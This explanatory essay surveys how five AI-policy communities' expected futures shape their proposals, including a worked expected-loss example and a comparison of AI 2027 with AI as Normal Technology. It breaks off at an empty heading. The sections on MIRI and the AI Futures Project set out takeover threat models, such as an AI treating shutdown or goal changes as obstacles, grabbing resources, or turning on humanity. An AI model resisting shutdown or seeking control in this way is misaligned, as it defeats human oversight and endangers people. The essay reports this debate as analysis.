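# The futures that rival AI communities expect, and what they mean for coordination

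## How an expected future shapes a policy position

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy disagree about what governments and companies should do. Their proposals range from a global treaty that would shut down the most advanced projects, to licenses for developers, to a deliberate effort to speed AI up. They also disagree about what AI will become, how fast it will get there and who will control it, and the two disagreements are closely related. The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* even describes most AI debates as arguments about futures that nobody has seen.

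Five communities recur in these disputes. The AI safety community works to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. The AI ethics community studies and opposes the harms that AI does to people now, such as discrimination and surveillance. Accelerationists regard faster technological progress as a moral imperative. The national-security community, which includes defense officials and strategists, treats AI mainly as a source of power in the rivalry between states. The open-source community wants developers to release open weights, which are a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. These groupings are loose, and some people belong to two of them, though many belong to none.

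Members of each community have a baseline future, which they expect if policy does not change, and a scenario set, which is the range of futures they treat as possible. A proper description of a scenario set also lists the futures it leaves out, because people do not make sacrifices to prevent an outcome they have ruled out.

### Forecasts, causes and values

A forecast alone does not imply a policy, because the argument for a policy also needs causal and value premises. A forecast premise is a claim about what will happen, such as that AI will match people across nearly all cognitive work by 2030. A causal premise is a claim about what leads to what, such as that licensing would make developers more careful. A value premise is a claim about what is good, or about how much one outcome matters against another, such as how many years of delay to new medicines a small cut in the risk of extinction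 would justify.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, use a finer scheme of five types. They add definitions, because two people can argue about when "human-level AI" will arrive while meaning different things by it. They also add claims about present facts, which they treat as the same kind of belief as forecasts, differing only in tense. They used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then looked for where opposing chains diverge.

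One of the pairs compared is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. LeCun thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them through gradual development. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree on a forecast, whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and on a causal question, whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The comparison covers only what the two said in interviews, which may not reflect how they came to hold their views.

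### One rule and four verdicts

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule for AI developers. The rule costs society *c* = 1 unit and removes a share *r* = 10% of the risk of an accident that would cost *L* = 100 units. If the accident has probability *p* without the rule, the rule saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average, and someone who reasons by expected losses supports it when this product is larger than *c*.

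Ana puts the risk at 25%. For her the rule saves 0.25 × 0.10 × 100 = 2.5, which is more than its cost of 1, so she supports it. Ben accepts all her other figures but puts the risk at 1%, so for him the rule saves 0.1 and he opposes it. Carla also puts the risk at 1% and expects the same accident as Ben, but she counts it as a loss of 2,000, perhaps because she gives weight to the future generations it would cut off. For her the rule saves 2, and she supports it. Dan shares Ana's estimates of the risk and the loss but thinks the rule removes only 0.1% of the risk, perhaps because developers would move abroad. For him the rule saves 0.025, and he opposes it.

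| Person | Risk without the rule | Share of risk the rule removes | Size of the loss | Expected saving | Verdict at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 10% | 100 | 2.5 | Supports |
| Ben | 1% | 10% | 100 | 0.1 | Opposes |
| Carla | 1% | 10% | 2,000 | 2 | Supports |
| Dan | 25% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.025 | Opposes |

Ana and Carla would sign the same open letter, but Ana shares Dan's forecast and Carla shares Ben's. An observer who saw only the signatures would probably conclude that the supporters are the people who expect disaster, and would be wrong about half of the group.

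Rearranging the formula gives the level of risk at which each of them would switch sides, *c* / (*r* × *L*). It is 10% for Ana and Ben, 0.5% for Carla and 1,000% for Dan. Dan's threshold is impossible to reach, because even if he were certain that the accident was coming, he would expect the rule to save only 0.1. The level of risk is therefore a crux for Ana and Ben, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger question. Only evidence about the rule itself, not a more alarming forecast, would change Dan's mind.

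Changing the proposal or one person's beliefs can reveal differences that a single vote hides. If all four agree that a different rule, also at a cost of 1, would remove half of the risk, Dan now expects a saving of 12.5 and supports it. Ben expects a saving of 0.5 and still says no. If Ana is instead persuaded that the risk is 1%, she drops her support for the original rule, while Carla, who already believed that, keeps hers.

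In real disputes, people can argue about the cost of the rule as well as the risk. An accelerationist could accept all of Ana's other figures but put the cost at 5, because the rule delays growth and cures, and therefore oppose it. Some people reject the multiplication itself. The Cosmos Institute describes much of the debate over existential risk as a disagreement about how to reason under radical uncertainty, in which one side wants precaution wherever a loss would be irreversible and the other distrusts any rule that rests on predictions.

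### Positions are weak evidence of reasons

Self-interest can lead to a position without these premises. A firm whose managers agree with Ana on every figure, and so think the rule is good for society, still has a reason to lobby against it if the firm would pay half the cost (0.5) and receive 1% of the benefit (0.025). Loyalty can also lead to a position, since plenty of people adopt the view of their party or profession without ever doing the calculation.

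Survey data leave the same ambiguity. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk support regulation more, as do people who know more about it. Political ideology and trust in government did not shape these preferences. This is decent evidence that views about AI risk influenced support for regulation in a way that party politics did not. But Ana and Carla could both answer "high risk", since the phrase can describe either a likely harm or an unlikely but enormous one.

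In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) gave American participants short stories about two managers who disagree, in one case over opening a daycare center at work. The managers might disagree because only one thinks the center would help parents, or because only one thinks the company has a duty to help. When the story gave no reason, participants blamed differing beliefs about cause and effect (3.94 on a five-point scale) more than moral differences (3.50). The experiment concerned office disputes, but a mediator who makes the same guess about an AI dispute will bring data even when the dispute is about duties.

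Asking people for their reasons helps, but less with values than with forecasts. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers in the podcast interviews stated 95% of their forecast premises outright but left about 43% of their value premises unsaid. The language models inferred the unsaid premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent. Better evidence comes from asking each side for probabilities, seeing whether those probabilities change when new facts emerge, and watching how people respond to a range of proposals, as with Dan and the stronger rule.

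### What evidence can settle

The source of a dispute affects how rivals might come to act together. Koçak and colleagues expect forecast disputes to narrow as evidence accumulates and causal disputes to narrow through research and critical tests. Disputes over values call for reframing or negotiation. Ana and Ben could agree now on which warning signs would raise Ben's estimate, then wait for them. Ben and Carla already agree on the facts, so waiting for evidence would not settle their dispute, but they can still bargain. If the government finds a way to run the same rule at a cost of 0.05, Ben should accept it by his own figures, and neither of them has to give up a value.

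Onlookers also seem to think that moral disagreements are harder to resolve, but the evidence is mixed. In Koçak and colleagues' workplace experiments, participants predicted whether fictional managers would come to agree. In the last experiment, 475 participants rated a purely moral disagreement as less likely to end in agreement than a purely causal one. The first had found no difference, and in the second, people rated the causal disagreement as, if anything, harder to settle.

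The political scientist Roger Pielke draws a similar line in *The Honest Broker* (2007) with two thought experiments. In the first, a group in an auditorium must decide whether to shelter in the basement from an approaching tornado. Everyone wants to survive, so information about the storm settles the question. In the second, the same group must decide whether to permit abortion in their community, and no amount of information will bring them to agreement. Pielke thinks that when scientists treat the second kind of question like the first, people smuggle their political preferences into the science.

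Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, objected to this division in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a review of the book for American Scientist (2008). She wrote that the line between the two kinds of politics moves as knowledge grows; emitting carbon, for example, was a matter of lifestyle until climate science changed that. Experts can also calm a conflict of values by narrowing the options. In Britain, the Warnock Commission's 1984 report set a 14-day limit on regulated embryo research, a rule that people with opposed moral views could live with.

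AI fits neither of Pielke's cases well. LeCun and Yampolskiy want the same thing, as the people in the auditorium do, but they have no evidence comparable to a radar image of the storm. When evidence will not arrive in time, an accepted procedure can stand in for it. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida. Nobody ever settled the factual question of who had received more votes there. The Supreme Court ended the contest after 36 days, and Americans broadly accepted the new president because they accepted the rules.

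### When the position comes first

People can also reason backward, adopting the forecast that suits a policy they already want. Sarewitz's main argument is that a complex subject offers respectable facts to support every side, and each side picks those that fit its interests and values. For example, conservatives most strongly insisted that the science was good enough to go ahead with the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository, while liberals said the science was good enough to act on climate change. Each side's standard of proof changed with the policy. If Ben says 1% because he dislikes regulation, a better estimate of the risk will not change his view much. Sarewitz concludes that people have to settle the underlying values through politics before science can help.

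The Cosmos Institute suspects that where evidence about AI is lacking, people rely on philosophy, political intuition or tribal identity, and that they tend to hold the same sets of logically unrelated opinions. It offers this as an observation, without data.

Political scientists have a worked-out theory of how such bundles hold together. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain policy conflicts that last a decade or more. People who share beliefs and coordinate their actions form a coalition, and Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, a chapter he wrote with Christopher Weible, sorts those beliefs into three layers:

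- Deep core beliefs concern human nature, liberty against equality, or government against markets. People mostly acquire them in childhood and hardly ever change them.
- Policy core beliefs apply to a whole policy field. They include whose welfare counts and how serious the field's problems are.
- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules of a single program or the causes of a problem in one place. Evidence can shift these, though it may take ten years or more.

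People in rival coalitions filter new information through their existing beliefs, and they come to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Sabatier calls this exaggeration the "devil shift". Change in the policy core usually requires a shock, such as a disaster or a change of government.

Evidence may not settle every forecast. In Sabatier's scheme, the seriousness of a field's main problem belongs to the policy core, which evidence rarely changes. That would include how dangerous AI is overall, even though this sounds like a forecast. Whether one reporting requirement would catch accidents is a secondary matter, more open to evidence. If Sabatier is right, agreement is most likely on secondary matters, so Ana may have an easier time with Dan, who doubts the requirement, than with Ben, who doubts the danger. Around Lake Tahoe, for example, people who want to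 develop land and people who want to preserve it might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

The framework has trouble accounting for self-interest. Sabatier cites research on offshore oil leasing in which self-interest mattered more among economic groups than among ideological ones, and another study in which politicians gave up core beliefs for party unity and votes. The framework may also fit new policy fields poorly. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) expect beliefs in a young field to be fluid and fragmented, and expect shared opponents, trust or material interest to bring allies together as much as shared convictions do. AI policy is partly such a field, so two organizations that campaign together on an AI bill may share only an opponent.

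Jasanoff's own work on sociotechnical imaginaries, an idea she introduced with Sang-Hyun Kim in 2009, offers another way to understand how an expected future influences policy. She later defined these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that advances in science and technology make attainable. The idea at first concerned nations, but *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) recounts that Jasanoff widened it in 2015 to include companies, social movements and professional societies, so it can be applied to the AI communities too. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as both the ends of policy and a means of justifying it: a government invests in a technology because of the future it imagines, and each advance then confirms that it was right to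 invest.

An imaginary is therefore part forecast and part value, since it presents a future as both attainable and good. Someone who holds one may not be able to say which part persuades them, and this limits how cleanly anyone can sort a real dispute into the three types of premise.

Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes over AI that are now about forecasts and causes may harden into conflicts of identity and value, and that some ways of resolving them would then no longer work. Early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, but *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, notes that later developments have called this into question.

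## The futures that five communities expect

None of the five communities has published a list of the futures it considers possible, so readers have to infer one from the futures its members expect, warn against or never mention. Omissions are the least reliable evidence, because writers leave things out for many reasons, including lack of space. The texts also differ in purpose. Some are forecasts, others are manifestos or strategies, and one explains how a small institute does its research.

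*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) draws this kind of inference about three of the communities, using one text for each. With more texts, the same approach can answer six questions about all five communities: how fast they expect AI to change things, what drives the change, which outcome they fear most, what they treat as fixed, whom they expect to act, and which policies follow.

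### AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, holds one of the community's most pessimistic positions. In the 2025 essay *The Problem*, MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expect progress to continue past the human level without pausing, as it did in the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. They also expect AI to take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement.

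Their argument that this ends in extinction starts with an AI that can finish long, complicated projects. Such an AI has to keep working around obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does whatever its opponent plays, and people who try to switch it off or change its goal are obstacles too. Developers cannot reliably choose the goal, because training shapes how a system behaves without settling which goal it pursues. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to love junk food. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and control, so the AI ends up competing with people for both. Developers get only one try, because tests on a system with no chance of seizing power are weak evidence of how a system with that chance will behave. MIRI's leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene aggressively.

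MIRI thinks researchers will almost certainly not solve alignment in time. Alignment is the problem of making a superintelligence pursue the goals its developers intend, and MIRI thinks solving it could take several generations of researchers. It wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence everywhere, and to start by building an "off switch". This would involve tracking the specialized hardware, confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites and agreeing on a chain of command for a shutdown. A MIRI team has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The team acknowledges that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets and that inspections could leak sensitive information, but it thinks a race would be worse.

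The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects superhuman AI to change the world more within a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as the median date for full automation of AI research and development. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. He also fears a world in which a president or a few chief executives command all the capable AIs, and points out that superintelligence would be very useful in a domestic power struggle, where nuclear weapons are little use. The group wants the United States and China to make a verified deal to slow down AI development.

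The AI Futures Project's forecasts allow for slow progress, but both of its long scenarios assume fast progress. Its forecasters estimate when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI tools. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and a colleague's was mid-2030. Both had moved earlier by a year or more, mostly because AI coding had improved faster than they expected. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a third forecaster gave the milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance that it takes longer. Even in the scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the two governments had not stepped in.

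By contrast, the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) allows for a significant slowdown, in which developers still find new ways to use the AI they have. Anyone who considers that future a serious possibility has a reason to prefer measures that would be worth having even if superintelligence never came. MIRI makes a version of this argument for the off switch, which could also, for example, stop bots from spreading misinformation on a large scale during an epidemic.

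Safety advocates disagree sharply over whether warnings will come in time. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the moderate plan in his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Its supporters would keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay in the race, study how AIs form goals, and decide what to do next once dangerous systems are closer and easier to understand. MIRI compares this plan to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid and does not expect a warning clear enough to justify waiting.

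The same split appears in how people judge Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded over safety concerns. *A guide to the AI tribes* reports that people around Yudkowsky tend to see a hypocrite advancing the technology it warns about. People around Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that has spent more than $530 million on AI risk, tend to see a cautious company that might prevent disaster. Justen, who wrote the guide, discloses working for a journalism center that Coefficient Giving funds.

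### AI ethics

The ethics texts give almost no dates for the arrival of powerful AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after a disputed exit from Google, works with communities that AI usually serves badly. DAIR's *Research Philosophy* does not forecast what AI will be able to do. It commits the institute to paying community members who take part in research, putting their needs ahead of deadlines and studying the people who hold power in the industry. DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse an AI system as well as reshape it. The MacArthur Foundation's grant page, *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, gives DAIR's founding belief as "AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable".

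Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, are more openly skeptical in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term and chatbots as machines that produce plausible text without understanding it. In their account, companies and investors drive the change by selling managers tools that become an excuse for layoffs, worse jobs and poorer public services. They think promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both make the product look more powerful than it is. *Artificial Power* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, similarly describes talk of AGI as a way for the largest companies to win money and political favors.

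These writers most fear that AI will gradually entrench existing inequality and surveillance. Typical examples in a Prospect column are systems that use biased information to make decisions about criminal justice or social benefits, and training data that overrepresents Britain and the United States. They expect affected communities, workers and regulators to act, and they favor policies such as labor protections, limits on the largest companies and a real option to reject a harmful system.

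The writers deliberately leave superintelligence out of this set because they reject the idea. Their rejection is partly a forecast, though, and the evidence has moved against it. The UK government's scenario report finds that AI in 2026 already works with high autonomy and surpasses experts in some domains, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is an overhyped text generator. Much of the ethics agenda still applies. A racially biased sentencing tool does harm whether or not superintelligence arrives, and more capable surveillance would make concentrated power a worse problem.

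The community is also less uniform than DAIR's text suggests. Some of its best-known work improves AI products from inside the companies that make them. At Google, for example, Gebru helped create model cards, the standard documents that describe a model's uses and limits. Justen thinks the field has since merged into a broader left-leaning coalition that dislikes AI in its current form and objects to its water and energy use and its effects on copyright and critical thinking. This coalition may include both researchers who want fairer facial recognition and activists who want none.

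### Accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, described the best-known accelerationist future in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. In this future, intelligence and energy reinforce each other's growth, and free markets spread the gains. Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that more technology can solve any material problem, as Oldenburg and Papyshev quote him. He gives no timetable, since the speed depends on how far governments let entrepreneurs build. The policy that follows is mostly that governments should not interfere.

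Andreessen fears stagnation. As the Prospect columnist sums up the argument, anyone who slows AI has the blood of future generations on their hands. The columnist adds that doomers, as critics call people who fear extinction from AI, also believe they are protecting countless future people. The two sides hold similar values on this point and disagree mainly about whether developing AI quickly would save those people or kill them.

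Some accelerationists do hold unusual values. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in late 2022 with an anonymous account called BasedBeffJezos. The person behind the account wanted intelligence to spread through the universe and capture ever more energy, and thought it would have to leave biological bodies to do so. On this view, AI replacing humanity might not count as a loss. Andreessen and others popularized a milder version in which the benefits go to people.

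By 2025 accelerationists had allies in the White House, and the future they expected had become more national. The 2023 manifesto had described government mainly as an obstacle. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would be won by building, not by worrying about safety. Justen describes a "Tech Right" around Andreessen and David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, that wants to put America first, speed up development and keep regulation light. In December 2025 President Trump, with Sacks beside him at the signing, ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Sacks later left the post and started a political action committee on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about the technology.

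Accelerationist writing mentions loss of control only as a fantasy of its opponents. Semafor reported in July 2026 that accelerationists had dismissed *AI 2040* because they rejected the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. The safety texts do not claim this is inevitable, and MIRI's figure of 90% applies only if governments fail to act. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and want to reach the abundance safely. Accelerationist writing also rarely mentions people who lose out permanently, because the manifesto assumes that growth eventually reaches everyone.

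That assumption divides the American right. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* contrasts Sacks and Andreessen with conservatives who see AI as a tool for subjugating ordinary Americans, a prospect the broadcaster Steve Bannon calls "technofeudalism". Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* puts Elon Musk and Peter Thiel on Sacks and Andreessen's side, and Marjorie Taylor Greene and Tucker Carlson on the other.

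### National security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency to 2027 and concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by then, and that vast numbers of automated researchers could next make a decade of progress in about a year. The speed and cause of change are much the same as in the AI safety texts, but the danger he put first was China reaching superintelligence before the United States with the help of stolen secrets. He expected the US government to take over the effort by 2027 or 2028, as it had with the atomic bomb, and he wanted AI companies to guard their work against spies.

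Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They reasoned that if one country raced for dominance, rival states would sabotage its data centers with cyberattacks or, if necessary, bombs. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make the threat of sabotage credible, keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and manufacture more chips at home.

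The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is both a national-security text and an accelerationist one. It describes AI as a race that America must win by speeding up innovation, building infrastructure and exporting American AI to allies. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same framing in a White House order from earlier that year, which in their reading treats regulation as a possible hindrance to American supremacy.

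All three documents take the rivalry with China as given. They give little attention to a lasting joint halt, although Aschenbrenner imagined offering China a deal once the United States was well ahead. MIRI rejects their underlying premise that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. Its researchers write that if you build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), "the ASI has you". In that case, it matters very little which country builds one first. Aschenbrenner trusted the US government's chain of command with superintelligence more than a company's chief executive, but Kokotajlo thinks a president might use superintelligence to end American democracy.

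Justen doubts that the "China hawks" form a community. Nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China, and they use that goal to justify opposite policies. Traditional hawks and safety advocates want strict limits on chip exports so that China falls behind. The Tech Right wants to sell chips freely so that the world comes to depend on American technology. Safety advocates also argue that domestic regulation would help beat China, because it builds trust and speeds adoption.

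### Open source

On October 31, 2023, just before the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. The signatories, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted that people could misuse openly released models, but argued that people could misuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They worried that hasty regulation would concentrate power in a few companies.

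In a public letter of July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted that open models would win because so many developers would improve them, as the free operating system Linux had won against closed versions of Unix. He also took espionage for granted, and thought that closing American models would not keep them from China and would mostly deprive universities and small businesses. The AI Futures Project's 2026 estimate is compatible with a short American lead. The project put the best Chinese models about four months behind on one index of capabilities, though it suspected that the index understates the gap.

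A year later, the fear had changed to include a world in which researchers everywhere build on Chinese systems. In August 2025 Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). He argued that Chinese labs had overtaken American ones in open models and that the United States should fund a lab with more than 10,000 of the best chips to catch up. This argument appeals to national-security officials in a way that the Mozilla statement did not, and the AI Action Plan also encourages open models.

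None of these positions depends on when AGI arrives. They also don't account for a model so dangerous that a single release would be a disaster, because a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Zuckerberg moved toward that worry in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. The positions also differ on what counts as open. Meta published weights under its own license, while the "truly open" in Lambert's title also covers the training data and code.

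Part of the AI safety community wants something similar. Kokotajlo would require companies to publish how they train their models and would let other firms and countries catch up, since he fears a monopoly. In a comment on the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader objected that AI has advanced so quickly because ideas are shared freely, and wanted penalties for researchers who spread new techniques. A member of the project replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

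### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy on four dimensions: what kind of future each text describes; who wins and loses in that future, and which values come first; whether AI continues earlier technological progress or breaks with it; and how much room people have to change course.

They summarize the three futures as collapse, acceleration and repair. MIRI puts survival first and looks to central, global coordination. Andreessen values ambition and achievement and trusts markets. DAIR values solidarity and care, and wants the people whom technology affects to help direct it. It is the only one of the three that treats not building something as a principled choice.

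Their main finding is on the fourth dimension, where they judge all three texts to be deterministic because each presents the future as fixed unless society adopts the author's remedy. They argue that this narrows the policies that governments consider, and they recommend a pragmatic alternative in which regulators record actual harms, run pilot programs and revise the rules as they learn. They mention South Korea's response to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government acted quickly and kept adjusting. They also address the objection that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, replying that most AI failures today are visible and come in stages. MIRI and the moderates in AI safety disagree about whether that will remain true, and the two scholars leave the question open.

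MIRI would probably dispute the word "deterministic". A section of its essay explains how to avert the catastrophe, and its 90% estimate applies only to its baseline future. A person can hold a grim baseline without believing that the future is fixed. DAIR has an even stronger case against the label, since it was founded on the belief that AI is not inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that DAIR rejects determinism, but they still infer determinism from its view that current funding and institutions steer AI toward entrenching inequality.

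A larger limit is that one text represents each community. If the AI Futures Project had represented AI safety instead of MIRI, the worst outcome would have included a seizure of power by a few people, and the remedy would have been a slowdown with broad access to AI instead of a ban. The texts date from 2022, 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT appeared partway through that period, so some differences may reflect what each author had seen AI do. DAIR's text was never meant as a forecast. The comparative study is presented as a snapshot and does not try to show how these ideas reach policymakers. The national-security and open-source communities have no text of their own in the comparison.

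### People and groups that do not fit

Other observers group the communities differently. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) has no separate group for open source. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* also counts three sides, but groups Gebru with Klon Kitchen, a conservative national-security analyst, because both worry most about AI and power, though they would presumably disagree about whose power is the problem.

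Several prominent people belong to two communities. Hendrycks organized a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI before he wrote about deterrence, and Aschenbrenner worked on alignment before he wrote about China. Andreessen is an accelerationist who also defends open source. Justen notes that accelerationists accuse large companies of citing safety to win rules that hurt smaller rivals and open developers. Margaret Mitchell created model cards with Gebru and others, then went to work at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

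People's expectations also change. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, as fast as possible, because he thought it would end human suffering. By 2023 he was calling for a complete shutdown. His later writing still treats human survival as the goal, so he had largely changed his mind about what such a machine would do, because he no longer believed that anyone knew how to make one benevolent.

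Some participants in these disputes belong to none of the five communities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, and Justen says they have no movement behind them. Another group, populists who oppose AI, does have a movement. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview with Qureshi (2026), said they see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to take power from everyone else. Most of them protest or vote against data centers, though someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

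The table gives the most common position in each community's texts, and many members would reject at least one entry in their own column.

| | AI safety | AI ethics | Accelerationists | National security | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected speed** | Superhuman AI possibly within a few years | Harm already under way; no date for AGI | As fast as governments allow | AGI plausible by 2027 for Aschenbrenner; no date in the other texts | No shared timetable |
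| **What drives it** | AI that does AI research | Company money, power and hype | Markets, energy and intelligence | Computing power and rivalry between states | Many developers building on shared models |
| **Worst outcome** | Extinction, or a few people in control of all AI | Entrenched inequality and surveillance | Stagnation, and lives lost to delay | A rival state's dominance, or a war to prevent it | Control by a few firms, or dependence on Chinese models |
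| **Treated as fixed** | Alignment will not be ready in time | Companies will serve themselves unless people resist | Technology and markets bring progress | China will compete | Models and ideas will spread |
| **Who should act** | Governments, above all the US and China | Affected communities, workers and regulators | Entrepreneurs, with federal support since 2025 | The US government | Developers, companies and public funders |
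| **Policies** | A worldwide halt or a verified slowdown | A right to refuse systems, labor protections, limits on large firms | Few rules, and federal action against state AI laws | Secure labs, deterrence, chip policy | Few limits on releasing weights, and money for open models |

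## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two texts published in April 2025 came to represent opposite ends of the argument over AI's future. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month scenario of a rapid jump to superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The essay came out two weeks after the scenario by coincidence. Later that year the two groups wrote down the forecasts they shared, which can now be compared with what has happened.

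### Two causal stories

*AI 2027* begins with small changes. In mid-2025 companies advertise agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them. Coding agents do better and sometimes save programmers days of work. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its agents to speed up its own research, which produces better agents that speed it up further. Over the course of 2027 the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China and its AI wipes out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain stops to fix the AI, and a small group of officials and executives ends up controlling it.

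This loop runs almost entirely inside one company, using code and computers the company already has. Hospitals and factories change later, once a superintelligence sets out to transform them.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws change to make the most of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they think even very fast progress in research would take decades to reach the whole economy. The slowest part is diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and daily life. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Surveys by the American Medical Association found that 11% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion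 on a diagnosis in 2023, and about 12% in 2024. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that building very capable AI requires feedback from the real world, which a company can't get by running more experiments on its own computers. It therefore does not expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, a concept it considers incoherent as usually defined.

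A simple calculation, which appears in neither text, shows where the two forecasts differ. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in a research project instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then runs at most 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast. The limit is 2 with half of the work automated and 10 with 90% automated, and there is no limit when all of it is automated. This fits the forecast in *AI 2027*, which expects progress to accelerate dramatically only once AI has taken over AI research completely. Now suppose that 20% of the project's time is spent waiting for something researchers can't speed up, such as learning how a product fails when real customers use it. Even with every research task automated, the project runs at most five times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI development is like this second project, and that the delays grow longer at each later stage.

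Each side's policies follow from the future it expects. The AI Futures Project wants governments to slow the loop before it escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to absorb unforeseen shocks. They argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### The joint essay

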